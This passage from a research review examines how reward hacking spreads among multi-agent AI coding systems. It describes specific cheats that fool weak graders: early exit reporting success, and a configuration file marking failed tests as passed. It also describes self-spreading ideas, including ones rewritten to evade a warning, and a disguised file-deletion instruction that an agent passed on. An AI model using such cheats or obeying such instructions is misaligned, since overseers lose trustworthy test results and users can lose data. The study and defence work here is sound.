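Clearing the context returned agents to roughly their starting rate, which was far from zero. It also doesn't remove code left in a shared project. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this with chains of fresh agents in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They first trained small open models on coding tasks with a weak automatic grader until the models learned to cheat it. One cheat made the test program exit early and report success. Another added a configuration file that made failed tests show as passed.

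An untrained agent then read several of a trained agent's passing submissions before solving a different task. The next agent read that agent's passing submissions, and so on for six agents. On the full set of tasks, honest submissions generally diluted the cheating along the chain, but on tasks that an agent solved in at most half of its attempts, cheating persisted in several chains after the original source had left.

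In one set of chains running Gemini 3.1 Pro, later agents added comments that justified ending the program early, and these comments grew more persuasive from agent to agent. Qwen3-235B cheated 12% of the time when given five submissions from the original source, and 67% of the time when given five from the sixth agent in a chain. A team that restarts its agents but keeps their code can therefore keep the trait, perhaps in a more contagious form.

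Files loaded at startup need particular attention because ideas in an agent's standing instructions spread far better than ideas in its other files. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that clearing a large network would require resetting most of the affected agents at once, because the remaining adopters could convert the others again. If the number of adopters doubles each generation and a reset clears 190 of 200, the total would return to 200 in fewer than five generations. Making more than half of the agents immune during the reset would prevent this regrowth if agents meet at random.

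### Warnings from other agents

In the reproduction number, *R* = *qτλ*, warnings mainly reduce *q*, the chance that one exposure converts an agent.

In Vaid's unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one of their six teammates was a cheater. When an honest agent sent one chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and with two messages, 2 did. If every agent showed its work once to six neighbors, *R* at these rates would be about 4.6 without a warning, 0.9 with one and 0.15 with two. These estimates are upper limits because they assume exposure caused all the cheating.

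Warnings also reduced cheating in the networks of 256 agents. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated when the 64 planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. The silent networks had started at 11%, so the warnings seem to have prevented most of the increase. If agents had been able to read only their neighbors' warnings, about 17% would have received none, because they had no planted honest neighbor. Removing links to contain a trait can therefore also block warnings against it.

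The timing of a warning also matters. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. An honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note and 81 without it. That record labeled the cheat as accepted, which may explain the note's failure better than its position does.

### Warnings in the standing instructions

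Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the standing instructions of the agents that would meet a carrier. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. With the warning in place, none of the four action-prompting ideas they tested spread. They then had a language model rewrite the ideas over 15 generations to get past the warning, using transcripts of the failed attempts. None of the more than 150 versions spread beyond one hop among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

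The warned agent often persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its own instructions. This lowers *τ*, the number of exposures per link, as well as *q*, because the carrier stops exposing others.

The warning probably worked so well because these ideas can hardly spread unless they come with a request to pass them on. A cheat in a teammate's code can spread without one because agents leave their work where others read it. Forbidding the cheat did not stop most of Vaid's OpenAI agents from copying one that had been accepted. Telling agents how a trait will reach them may protect them better than forbidding the behavior, but nobody has compared the two for the same trait.

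In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, but only when the model recognized the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every openly harmful ideology, yet it still passed on an instruction to delete files from a user's home directory when the message described the deletion as cleaning up after a previous user.

The spread also depended on an agent's task, setting and role. Agents with coding tasks passed ideas on less often, mostly because leftover project files distracted the carriers. Agents trusted messages less when the prompt presented the exchange as social media. Agents with no defined role or task were the most susceptible, but giving them a personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect them.

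### Review and the fate of rejected work

An AI reviewer read each submission in Vaid and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of the 172 workers that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. The review kept bad code from being accepted but left the method where everyone could read it, so *τ* stayed the same. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected cheats would have stopped the spread.

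Hu and colleagues calculated what a reviewer could achieve if agents never saw rejected work. Suppose an agent reads *k* passing submissions and a small share *x* of them are cheats. It sees a cheat with probability of about *kx*, and then cheats successfully with probability *θ*. Without a cheat in view, it writes passing code of its own with probability *u*. Cheats then make up about *kxθ*/*u* of the work it passes on, so their share multiplies at each step by

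*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 10%, *R* is 0.63 if agents pass 80% of their tasks without cheating and 1.25 if they pass 40%. Cheating can therefore die out on easy tasks and grow on hard ones, even if agents are equally ready to copy it on both.

If a reviewer accepts a share *a* of the cheats and a share *g* of the other passing work, *R* is multiplied by *a*/*g*. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheats came with justifying comments. At 3.4, a reviewer that accepts all the other work could let through up to about 29% of the cheats and still keep *R* below 1. If it rejects half of the other work, that limit falls to about 15%. Rejecting other work weakens containment because it removes examples that would have diluted the cheats.

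Adding good examples has the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues mixed verified solutions into the submissions of Gemini chains and predicted that cheating would stop growing once these made up 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when there were no verified solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent. Adding verified solutions reduces exposure without removing a link, but it requires a supply of solutions checked with a better test.

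In tests, the AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but all of them also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let through more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the weak grader. Asking agents to inspect their own work reduced cheating for every model tested, but most models still cheated sometimes.

### Which models copy

The choice of model also changes *q*, sometimes by more than any warning. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat (0 of 84 cases), while three OpenAI models cheated in 58–96% of cases after seeing one.

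Hu and colleagues found that the two companies' models ranked in nearly the opposite order. The table gives their results for agents that had read ten passing submissions from the source that used the configuration-file cheat. The second column covers only agents whose first attempt failed. These agents then had up to eight rounds to revise their code after seeing the test output.

| Model | Cheated on the first attempt | Cheated after a failed first attempt |
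|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they shared no commercial model and gave their agents different choices. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly, were told not to cheat and could report the problem instead. Hu and colleagues' agents faced hard but solvable tasks, and their instructions did not forbid the cheat.

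Hu and colleagues also counted a cheat only if the code failed a stricter test. They did not count agents that copied the configuration file but also solved the task, so a strong programmer could appear more resistant than it was. GPT-5.5's jump from under 1% to 25% after a failure fits this explanation, although the test output may also have pushed it toward cheating. For Claude Opus 4.7, the second figure is low partly because many of its cheats had already passed on the first attempt. That figure also varied widely between runs.

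A model can resist one trait and readily copy another, so a single ranking of models by susceptibility would be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models most likely to copy cheats, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found it very resistant to self-spreading ideas unless its standing instructions were nearly empty. GPT-5.4 resisted the "AI supremacy" ideology in a coding team, yet it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to ideas that prompted an action.

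### Compared with the effect of architecture

Three of these studies changed both the architecture and something else.

| Study | Effect of architecture | Effect of other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Cheating at 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones | Warnings reduced cheating from 30% to 12%; on another problem it was 0% |
| Banerjee and Moghaddas | Belief reached 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones | Agents with "hardened" instructions never adopted the claim |
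| Papadopoulos and colleagues | A single gateway kept adoption of ideologies low | A warning stopped the action-prompting ideas almost completely |

In each case, the other change had at least as large an effect, but the comparisons are biased toward it. Vaid and Banerjee and Moghaddas rearranged links but kept the average number of neighbors the same, and cutting the number of links could have mattered much more. "Hardened" instructions, by contrast, are about as extreme as instructions can be. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the gateway in a coding team and the warning in brief meetings between pairs, using different ideas in each.

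Comparisons across studies are even weaker because the traits, models and starting rates differ. The outcomes also differ, ranging from a cheat in submitted code to a belief stated in one word. Near a threshold, any small change can have a very large effect, so the ranking may depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

The formula for *R* allows a rough comparison between warning agents and removing links. One warning in Vaid's small teams reduced *q* about fivefold. In a team of 15, replacing full connection with a star reduces the eigenvalue *λ* by a factor of 3.7, and a two-way chain reduces it by a factor of 7. The reductions in *q* and *λ* multiply, so a team could combine a warning with fewer links, provided the warning still reaches everyone.

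The *R* scale applies only while a trait is rare. Hu and colleagues note that even when *R* is below 1, cheating can still grow if it starts with a large share. A warning strong enough to stop the first few adoptions may therefore be too weak to reverse an established majority.
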